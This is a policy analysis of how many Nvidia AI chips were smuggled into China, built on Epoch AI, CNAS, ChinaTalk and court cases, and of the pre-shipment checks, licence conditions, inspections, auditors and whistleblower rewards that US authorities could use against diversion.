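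The omission matters less for arms, because a government usually licenses each export and shares responsibility for checking the buyer. During most of the period these cases cover, a company in Southeast Asia with no Chinese parent could buy AI servers without a licence. The seller's vetting was often the only check, and the seller earned the same amount wherever the servers went.

Suppose a server maker expects $10 million in profit from a $100 million order that looks slightly odd. If it investigates and refuses, it loses the $10 million. If it sells and the buyer diverts the servers, it could face a fine of up to twice the value of the order, or $200 million. But if authorities uncover one diversion in four, and can prove the seller knew in one in ten of those cases, the expected fine is only $5 million. Selling is then more profitable, even if the seller is certain the buyer will divert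 the servers. If authorities did not have to prove that the seller knew, the expected fine would be $50 million and the seller would have a strong reason to investigate.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out reputational damage and the risk of losing the right to export. Still, the example suggests why the standard of fault can matter as much as the number of inspectors. The strict liability that BIS now applies to sales to Chinese-owned companies changes the calculation when a buyer's ownership is unclear, but not when a buyer like Company-1 lies about where the servers will go.

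The evidence that sellers behaved this way is mixed. Teter's testimony is consistent with a company that did not want to look too closely, but also with one that saw nothing unusual in a start-up. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and counted its chips, and it gave up a customer worth billions of dollars without being formally ordered to. Super Micro's compliance team put Megaspeed on hold and audited Company-1. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the commercial incentive set an executive who wanted the orders against colleagues whose job was to stop some of them.

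An agency that used the framework for chips could add this as an enabling factor. For each case, it would record which warning signs the seller had, how the seller responded to them, and whether the people who approved the sale stood to gain from it. Investigators could establish whether they stood to gain from pay records and internal messages, which are often easier to get from an American company than shipping documents from a foreign front company.

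## How much diversion goes unseen?

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, and adding up the known cases gives neither a minimum nor a maximum. In April 2026 Epoch AI compiled a list of cases from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. The cases range from six chips handled by a college student to about 80,000 in the Super Micro case. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that measures each chip's speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

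The true figure could be higher, because some smugglers have escaped notice and some investigations are still secret. It could also be lower, because courts have tested few of the allegations and diverted chips do not always arrive. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, describes a Taiwanese case in which the authorities intercepted 56 of 64 servers bound for an unauthorised user, and only eight got through. Epoch AI excludes attempts that it knows failed, but its estimate may still include failures that nobody has reported.

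Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. This is a judgement about how much smuggling goes unnoticed and doesn't follow from the list.

### Two estimates of the same total

A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at each of these points. To estimate diversion, it took the list of allegations, reduced the number of chips to account for claims that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, and then scaled up the result to allow for undetected cases. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

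For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. *The Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoken to 25 of them. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and dividing by that share raises the total to about 146,000.

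The full model gives a higher number because a few sellers may be very large. For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to 20–200 because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for bigger sellers between April and July, when the United States blocked H20 sales and demand for smuggled chips rose. The median estimate for resale through 2025 is about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

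Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than the 615,000 that an equal weighting of the two medians would give, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate, which is the lower of the two. The combined median is higher because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, and both have long upper tails.

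For example, suppose two estimates each have an equal chance of being 200, 500 or 1,500. Each has a median of 500, but if you average one draw from each, the nine equally likely results have a median of 850, because a single 1,500 raises the average of any pair that includes it. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer, so the interval narrows. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is above those of both the diversion estimate (180,000) and the resale estimate (230,000).

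The two sides share some evidence, since several smugglers appear in both of Epoch AI's tables. Their errors are therefore not fully independent, and the combined interval is probably a little too narrow. Part of the rise to 660,000 comes from the method of averaging, not from new evidence.

### The diversion estimate by hand

A simplified version of the diversion side needs only four numbers:

alleged total × reporting accuracy × share that arrived ÷ detection rate

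282,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 540,000 H100e

The reporting accuracy of 0.8 and the detection rate of 0.25 are Epoch AI's medians. The arrival share of 0.6 is only an illustration. Epoch AI sets a range for each case instead of a single figure, from half to all of the chips for Super Micro and from none to all for Megaspeed. The midpoints of those ranges would imply an overall share of nearly 0.7.

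Changing only the detection rate gives very different totals:

| Share of diversion detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350,000 |
| 25% | 540,000 |
| 60% | 226,000 |
| 80% | 169,000 |

The estimate depends far more on the detection rate than on any other input. Varying reporting accuracy across Epoch AI's 90% interval, from 61% to 94%, moves the estimate only between about 410,000 and 640,000. With a detection rate of 60% or 80%, the estimate is smaller than the total of the allegations it is based on.

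Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimated total, because the high end comes from the 10% rate, which is the same in both places.

The central figure of 25% comes from comparisons with tax evasion, where Epoch AI cites a detection rate of 25%, and corporate fraud, where it cites 33%. It prefers these comparisons to one with drug smuggling because chip diversion leaves financial records, and because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments that nobody stopped. The comparison is reasonable but weak, because a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion it normally misses, but nobody has inspected a random sample of data centres in China.

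In the hand calculation, a 25% rate would mean that about 135,000 H100e arrived through known cases and 406,000 through unknown ones. The unknown part would equal six more schemes the size of Super Micro's, or almost 230 the size of Alan Hao Hsu's. Six more schemes as large as Super Micro's seem hard to hide, since each would need a server maker to deliver billions of dollars of equipment to an obscure customer. Hundreds of small ones are easier to imagine, and they fit press accounts of many small sellers in China. The real mix could be anything in between.

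### How much depends on Super Micro and Megaspeed

Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e of the alleged total and Megaspeed for 111,000. Together they make up almost nine tenths of it. Without them, the same hand calculation would give less than 60,000 H100e.

Even these two figures depend on an assumption about chip models. Epoch AI assumed that half of the Super Micro chips and 80% of the missing Megaspeed chips were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If all the chips had been H100s, the two cases would total 130,000 H100e instead of 252,000.

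Epoch AI treated the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases as separate, but the indictment of December 2026 links them. It alleges that Shuwei Shao, who financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, conspired with Liaw and Chang in the $2.5 billion Super Micro scheme, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Some servers in Epoch AI's Super Micro total may therefore have been meant for Megaspeed.

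Even then, a server would be double counted only if it appeared in both totals. The Super Micro figure covers servers delivered to Company-1. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Bloomberg in naming OBON, a firm in Bangkok, as the recipient of the roughly $2.5 billion of servers. The Megaspeed figure covers chips that Megaspeed itself imported and that Nvidia later failed to find. A server that OBON bought and sent to China for Megaspeed would appear only in the Super Micro figure, unless Megaspeed had also imported it under its own name, which would have defeated the purpose of using another buyer to conceal its role.

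The order through a Japanese company was for more than 1,000 servers, containing roughly 8,000 processors. If these were all B200s, they would equal about 20,000 H100e. If Epoch AI had counted all of them twice, correcting the mistake would lower the hand estimate by about 38,000, or 7%. The indictment makes some overlap possible, but it is weak evidence of a large overlap.

Nvidia's later statements about Megaspeed could matter much more. Grunewald reports that Nvidia, after visiting additional warehouses, said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, and that Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found there. It had told US officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

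If Nvidia is right, nearly all of the Megaspeed figure should be removed from the list. The alleged total would then fall to about 171,000 H100e and the hand estimate to about 330,000. The real drop should be somewhat smaller, because Megaspeed was the least certain of the large cases and the remaining chips should have an arrival share higher than 0.6.

### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

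Epoch AI's total is close to earlier estimates. In late 2023, an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, suggested that few chips were being smuggled but that larger operations were likely later. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle then because, until October, they could lawfully buy the A800 and H800, which were almost as good as the restricted chips. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) also examined possible routes and quantities that October.

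CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model included two routes. In one, shell companies bought small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, bought large quantities directly from server makers or chip companies, and smuggled some of them onward.

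Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 processors for servers and 400 for individual cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the researchers called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

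ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but that must be a mistake because Zakaria discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026.

| Estimate (H100e, median and 90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
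| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI derive different 2024 figures from the same CNAS estimate. Zakaria, in ChinaTalk, treated all 140,000 chips as H100s or similar. Epoch AI accounted for the older, slower A100s that made up about a third of the chips in the CNAS model. On that basis, ChinaTalk's total is almost 40,000 too high.

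The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers from CNAS and largely copied CNAS's range for how much each one sells. A mistake in the CNAS assumptions about sellers would therefore have affected all three estimates. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both relied on the Super Micro case and a *Financial Times* report of more than $1 billion in sales during the H20 ban. Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for comments on its report.

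ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Super Micro charges and 312,000 afterwards. Zakaria presents the jump as a sign of how uncertain the estimate is. How a newly discovered case should change an estimate of undiscovered smuggling depends on whether investigators have become better at finding smugglers, which the case alone can't show. If they have, the case should raise the estimated detection rate and leave the estimated total unchanged. If they haven't, it suggests that there is more smuggling than previously thought.

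### Why capture–recapture fails here

Researchers use capture–recapture to estimate the size of hidden populations without guessing a detection rate. Ecologists, for example, catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch another 80. If 20 of the 80 have marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, so the lake holds about 400. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. Researchers apply the same method to people by using the overlap between police and hospital records.

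Diversion and resale evidence look like two samples of the same population. One sample could be the 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's Super Micro entry, and the other the roughly 24,000 that Epoch AI derives from the *Financial Times* report. The capture-recapture formula would give a population of 160,000 chips if 12,000 were in both samples, and 800,000 if only 2,400 were.

Epoch AI doesn't know how many of the chips in the indictment are also counted in the *Financial Times* report. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro machines on the Chinese market, but it also mentioned Dell and Asus ones and gave no proportions. Even a Super Micro server might have come from a different smuggler. Both sources give quantities but no serial numbers, so nobody outside the investigations can match the chips one by one.

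Even if the overlap were known, the estimate could be wrong, because the method assumes that being on one list does not affect a chip's chance of being on the other. Reporters often follow up on court cases, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A scheme that supplies one big buyer directly may never reach the open market, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Capture–recapture might work reasonably well if investigators could read serial numbers in a fair sample of Chinese data centres and compare them with Nvidia's sales records. At present the overlap is unknown, so the method cannot establish the detection rate.

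### Evidence from other methods

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price Company-1 paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or around 180,000 H100e if the mix of models were the same.

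The direction of the gap fits smuggling well. A smuggler has a reason to lie when the servers leave Malaysia but much less reason when they enter China, where selling them is legal. But legitimate shipments of Malaysian-built servers through Singapore or Hong Kong could explain some of the gap, and some of the servers may not contain restricted chips. If most of them did, this route alone would have carried more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

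Official documents also capture only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked at six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents or trade data explicitly mentioned. It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Some recent claims are much larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis say in *No Red Flags* that their data shows restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million processors, at one per kilowatt.

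That conversion probably gives a slightly high figure. Grunewald writes that OBON's servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that they held about 80,000 chips, or at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would support about 1.2 million chips, or roughly 2.1 million H100e if the mix of chips was similar. This is above the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval. However, SemiAnalysis published its figure 11 months after the period Epoch AI covers, so some of the difference may come from chips smuggled in 2026.

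In *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed*, Zitron (2026) relays a claim from Culper Research that smuggling may account for over $43 billion of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year, more than 20% of the total. Culper is a short seller, which makes money when the shares of a company it criticises fall. Its figure therefore deserves less weight than an estimate from a group with no position in Nvidia's shares, though it could still be right.

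Grunewald also cites a report in *The Information*, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion and that about 240,000 restricted chips moved into China. If those chips arrived by the end of 2025 and did not overlap with known cases, they could account for more than half of the unseen chips in the hand calculation, or all of them if many were B200s. But the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is unclear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) describes the network as supplying either chips or access to their computing power, and says the account did not establish how much physically reached China. Rented access would not belong in these totals, because Epoch AI counts only chips that crossed the border.

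### Whether leaky controls still raise costs

Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power at Epoch AI's median estimate, about a fifth at its lower bound of 290,000, and more than half at its upper bound. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that they are about a quarter of the chips inside China, but 16% of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies when computing power rented abroad is included. People who quote different shares may therefore agree on the number of smuggled chips but compare it with different totals.

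A separate estimate by Nick Corvino, based on the computing needs of Chinese AI models, also came to about 2.8 million H100e, which gives ChinaTalk's total some support. But it is little help in estimating how many chips were smuggled. If smugglers had brought in twice as many chips as Zakaria estimated, the total would be about 3.3 million, still well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

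The share also depends on the unit. H100e measures arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. The H20 is weak by that measure, but its high memory bandwidth makes it very good at running finished models. CNAS therefore gave two shares for the computing power China acquired in 2024, with medians of 10% for training and 6% for running models.

CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the controls. It pointed out that of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 and with known hardware, just two had been trained on Chinese chips. The count shows how much Chinese developers wanted American hardware, but it doesn't separate smuggled chips from the A800s, H800s and H20s they had bought lawfully.

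Export controls can let many chips through and still make them scarcer. Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the American company xAI had at the end of 2025. Nobody knows how much China would have bought without the controls, but prices give some indication. Buyers paid around $50,000 per chip in three large orders on Epoch AI's list: the $103 million order, 2,400 chips for $120 million, and 4,800 chips for $230 million. The buyer in the $103 million order paid about twice the manufacturer's price. The mark-up on the largest order was only 28%, based on Epoch AI's figure of $180 million for the manufacturer's price.

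A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, while one who pays 28% more gets 22% fewer. Even so, a company that badly needs the chips may be willing to pay either markup.

Smuggled chips can also be hard to repair. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and it is unclear how well other engineers could fix one. The Chinese market has partly adapted. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops salvaging parts from dead boards of banned processors, and middlemen connecting buyers with suppliers.

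There are also signs that the supply of smuggled chips has been tight. OODAloop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs* relays a press report in which people in the industry said smuggling had become harder, partly because of US pressure. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek would have had less reason to accept that delay if it could easily get smuggled Nvidia chips, although it may also have had political reasons to use Chinese hardware.

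Other evidence points the opposite way. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* article from September 2024 reporting that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Rental prices also depend on electricity costs and how many data centres are half empty, so the low rents don't prove that the chips themselves were cheap. They are still hard to reconcile with a severe chip shortage at the time.

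Grunewald notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent years saying there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more chips to China. But The Straits Times reports that in December 2026 Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission it would delay its quarterly report, and said it was examining possible export control violations. Nvidia also says it is cooperating with the government.

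GamersNexus accuses the company of "playing all sides". Grunewald argues more specifically that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and still received them. This criticism is about how companies sell chips, and it would apply even if the total were near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

Some evidence suggests that lawful sales reduce smuggling. Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025. But the most sought-after smuggled chip during the ban was the B200, which is far faster than the H20. Chinese import restrictions have also prevented a proper test. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025, fewer than the number Nvidia originally could not find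 at Megaspeed.

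## What can sellers and governments check before and after delivery?

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, founded in 2024, orders 1,000 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 processors, from an American server maker. The company says it will rent out the computing power to businesses in Southeast Asia. At the average price Company-1 paid in the Super Micro case, the order would cost about $250 million. An order of this size is realistic. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) mentions charges against an Atlanta man who allegedly ordered 750 servers, for roughly $170 million, on behalf of a company in Thailand.

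The buyer could be an honest start-up, a shell company with no data centre, or a genuine cloud operator whose managers have agreed to send the servers on to China. All three will fill in the same forms, so a check is useful only if it helps tell the honest start-up from the other two.

Under the November 2026 rule, the seller needs a US licence to deliver to a Malaysian-owned company, so BIS will review the order as well.

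### Checks before shipment

The seller first establishes who the customer is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that exporters collect the company's registration number, owners and their shareholdings, directors, intended use and data centre address. The seller then compares the names with US government lists of restricted parties. This stops a blacklisted company that orders under its own name, but not a recently registered shell company, which will not be on any list.

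Sellers can also use commercial screening services, which combine company registers and other public records to find, say, a Chinese parent behind a Malaysian shareholder. They have a strong reason to pay for an ownership search, because BIS applies strict liability to sales to Chinese-owned companies. The search can miss owners in countries that publish little about who owns companies. It would also clear the complicit operator if Malaysians really do own it, because the ownership finding would be correct.

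The seller can next look for warning signs. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that May, lists eleven red flags, which fall into four groups:

- **Purchase history:** the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or has received far more since.
- **Presence:** the customer has a residential address, little or no website, premises that are really a law firm or virtual office, or an address it shares with a restricted party.
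- **Destination:** nobody will say where the chips will go or where the parent company is based; the named recipient is a freight forwarder or similar business; or the buyer is in a country that requires a licence.
- **Capacity and customers:** the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space, or a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

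The purchase-history flags are weak evidence by themselves. Together they flag every customer except those that were already buying advanced chips in 2022 and have not bought many more since. After four years of rapid growth in AI, they flag nearly all serious buyers, including the honest start-up in Kuala Lumpur.

Electrical capacity is a better test. Estimates for OBON's servers imply about 1.25 kilowatts per processor, so 8,000 processors need about 10 megawatts. That is also the size at which BIS advises sellers to examine a data centre more closely. A shell company can't easily fake a 10-megawatt power supply, although it can give the address of a data centre that has one. BIS therefore suggests getting a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there, and recommends confirming it through a site visit or an independent auditor.

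The complicit operator would also pass this test if it had a real building with room for 1,000 servers. It might fail if the seller added up all the operator's orders, since Company-1 allegedly bought more than it could house. But a seller knows only its own sales. If the operator ordered another 1,000 servers from a different seller, only Nvidia or BIS could see both orders.

Other warning signs appear too late for the server maker to notice. Morrison Foerster notes that ALX Solutions allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients and classified controlled chips as low-technology goods. In Operation Gatekeeper, workers allegedly put an invented brand on the products and declared some as "adapters". Shipping companies are better placed to question such a description, as are banks to ask why a Chinese firm with no visible part in the deal is paying for it.

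The customer then signs an end-user certificate. BIS suggests that the certificate name everyone in the transaction, the installation address and the headquarters of the customer's parent company. The customer also promises to follow US export rules and to impose them on its own customers. All three possible buyers will sign, so the signature hardly distinguishes them, but it makes it difficult for the complicit operator to claim later that it misunderstood the rules. Morrison Foerster also recommends contracts that let the seller audit the customer and suspend supply, and that require the customer to cooperate with government checks. Without such terms, the seller may have no right to enter the data centre once it has been paid.

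The seller or an auditor can compare the declared use with the customer's actual business, using company filings and financial statements. A property company that orders AI servers would fail this check. A cloud company is harder to judge because renting out computing power can explain almost any quantity of chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the check's effectiveness as low, and expect a sophisticated buyer to set up or acquire a company with a suitable business.

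### The conditions on H200 licences

Had the buyer been in Shanghai, it could not have expected a licence for B200s, but BIS would have considered an application for 1,000 servers with H200s under its January 2026 policy. The applicant has to certify or supply the following:

- **American supply:** the exports will not delay orders from US customers or take manufacturing capacity from them, and total exports of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States.
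- **Permitted users:** the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons programmes, and no barred party will get remote access.
- **Remote customers:** BIS receives a list of any cloud customers that are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries.
- **Buyer's procedures:** BIS receives a description of how the buyer screens its customers and physically protects the chips.
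- **Trained models:** a buyer that rents out computing power will not pass model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, to users not disclosed on the licence unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States confirms the performance of a sample from every shipment before it leaves.

The supply conditions have little to do with diversion. If American customers had received 1 million H200s, the cap would allow 500,000 to go to China and Macau, regardless of who used them. The conditions on users, customers and procedures do concern diversion, but the buyer supplies most of the information, and a dishonest buyer could describe an excellent screening procedure while leaving one customer off the list.

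The laboratory is the only independent checker the rule requires. It must have no stake in any party to the sale and may earn nothing from the export except its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time, so it has little reason to pass a bad shipment. Its tests measure only what the chips can do, so they would expose an exporter who shipped B200s as H200s but would not show who was going to use the chips.

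The rule sets no timetable for visits after delivery. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, which allows inspections but does not commit BIS to them. The US government also has a financial interest in approving sales. Morgan Lewis links a 25% tariff on these chips, introduced the day before the rule took effect, to the president's plan to take a quarter of the revenue from H200 exports.

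### Checks after delivery

In the Kuala Lumpur example, the cheapest check after delivery is for an auditor to compare the licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. If the servers went straight from the airport to Shanghai, the log should be missing or false. But if the complicit operator accepted the servers and sent them on a week later, every document could be genuine.

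Liability becomes harder to enforce once a distributor or reseller sells the chips on. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after that sale unless they had "knowledge" that the distributor or reseller intended to divert the chips. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but investigators may need its government's help to see its records or arrest its managers.

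An on-site inspection can show whether the servers are still there. Inspectors obtain the inventory and a rack plan beforehand, then count the machines and check a random sample of serial numbers. Because of the replica servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald say inspectors should also examine the labels for tampering, confirm that the equipment works, and verify the identity of the people showing them round.

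The sample can be fairly small if the diversion is large. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 servers are replicas. An inspector who picks 30 at random and switches them on has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are replicas, the chance falls to about 26%. A single visit would therefore probably detect the loss of hundreds of processors but miss the loss of a few dozen.

Inspectors also need to know which machines should be at a site. BIS's licence applications and export filings record what the seller shipped, not what the site currently holds. The general record-keeping rules don't require data centres to keep a current inventory, but operators in BIS's Data Center Validated End User programme, which approves trusted sites in advance, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act,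 which a House committee approved 42–0 in March, provides for periodic audits or inventories of exported chips beyond this programme.

An auditor with an inventory can compare the serial numbers the seller shipped with those the operator reports and those the inspector finds. Some differences are innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 processors at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, the Kuala Lumpur data centre would replace about 36 of its 8,000 processors a year. Repairs could therefore explain 40 missing serial numbers after a year, but not 400, and the operator should have the paperwork to prove that the repairs took place.

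Remote video inspections avoid most of the travel. Fixed cameras can film the servers and transmit to the auditor, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The main danger is fake video, which AI can now generate in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras with built-in cryptographic identities, each within view of another. Even a perfect video feed would show only the site that the buyer had declared. The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq missed a secret weapons programme because they concentrated on known facilities.

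A less familiar method is the random return request. BIS would pick processors at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Inspectors would not have to travel, and data centres already have procedures for removing faulty processors. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. An organised smuggler who had moved processors from Kuala Lumpur to southern China, a few hours away by air, might also manage to bring one back in time. Returning 30 from different racks would be much harder, especially if the owner had to use an established courier that recorded where it collected them.

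Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as follows.

| Check | Effectiveness | Access needed | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer and ownership screening | Medium | Not invasive | Yes |
| Independent audit of that screening | Medium | Not invasive | In similar form |
| Comparison of declared use with business | Low | Not invasive | In similar form |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | In similar form |
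| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed-camera inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | In similar form |
| Guided video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | In similar form |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | No |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements and are not based on field tests. They also made qualitative assessments of the money, burden on companies and extra work for BIS involved. They judged on-site inspections to be labour-intensive and best kept for high-risk exports, with video as the cheaper substitute. The "high" rating for on-site inspection seems right if somebody switches on the servers during the visit, but generous if the inspector only reads labels.

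### How much BIS can check

End-use checks are visits by BIS to confirm where exports went and how recipients use them. BIS (2025) calls them a "critical element" of its work, but it has few people abroad to carry them out. It had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that BIS conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all kinds of controlled products, and that a single officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Kuala Lumpur data centre would be one of many sites that officer could visit.

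Grunewald also estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. That is about 840 inspections a year. If BIS used all 1,500 of its checks on AI chips, leaving none for machine tools, aircraft parts or other goods, it could cover about 1.8 million chips.

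The number of chips abroad is probably much larger. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 22 million. If half of that is outside the United States and the average chip equals two H100s, monitoring the roughly 5.5 million chips abroad would take about 4,600 inspections a year. Both assumptions are rough, but even if the true number of chips were half as large, BIS's inspections would be too few.

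BIS is set to get more money, though perhaps less than it wants. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and the enacted budget was $235 million; the request for 2027 is $450 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The new request would add 290 enforcement agents and 40 officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The officers abroad matter more for the Kuala Lumpur order, because domestic agents cannot routinely visit a Malaysian data centre.

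Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The agents and their support staff would cost nearly $152 million. A $252 million settlement in February 2026 would more than cover that, but it was the second-largest standalone penalty in BIS's history. An agency that has to justify its budget by its fines has a reason to pursue large American companies before small foreign front companies, which often can't pay.

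### Private auditors

Grunewald proposes letting private companies do most of the inspecting. BIS would accredit auditors, such as accounting or product-testing firms, and approve their plans. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one, either as a licence condition or in return for an exemption from licensing. The auditor would make random visits and report suspected violations to BIS.

Grunewald estimates that the audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $20,000 a year for the 8,000 processors in Kuala Lumpur. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve international travel and a day in a data centre. But even at ten times the price, a year of audits would cost less than 0.1% of the $250 million order.

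The more serious objection is that the importer pays the auditor. An honest start-up wants a quick, cheap audit, a complicit operator wants one that finds nothing, and either can hire a different auditor. One Super Micro defendant allegedly coordinated with a "friendly" auditor. Grunewald replies that BIS can penalise auditors that fail to carry out their approved plans. That would deter auditors from skipping visits, but an auditor could make every scheduled visit and still deliberately ignore evidence of diversion.

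BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself, or by re-inspecting a few audited sites and withdrawing accreditation from firms that missed obvious replicas. Either option would require staff. Grunewald expects, with high uncertainty, that a team of 6 to 14 people could run the programme. Even an imperfect scheme would probably be better than the present position, in which most data centres abroad can expect no visit.

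### Rewards for insiders

Smuggling 1,000 servers takes many people to repack the crates, book the freight and account for the missing servers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed unanimously on 20 May 2026, would pay such people to report it. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting portal and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A person whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30% of the money collected, and employers could not retaliate. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, but the full House had not yet passed the legislation when NTD reported on it in May.

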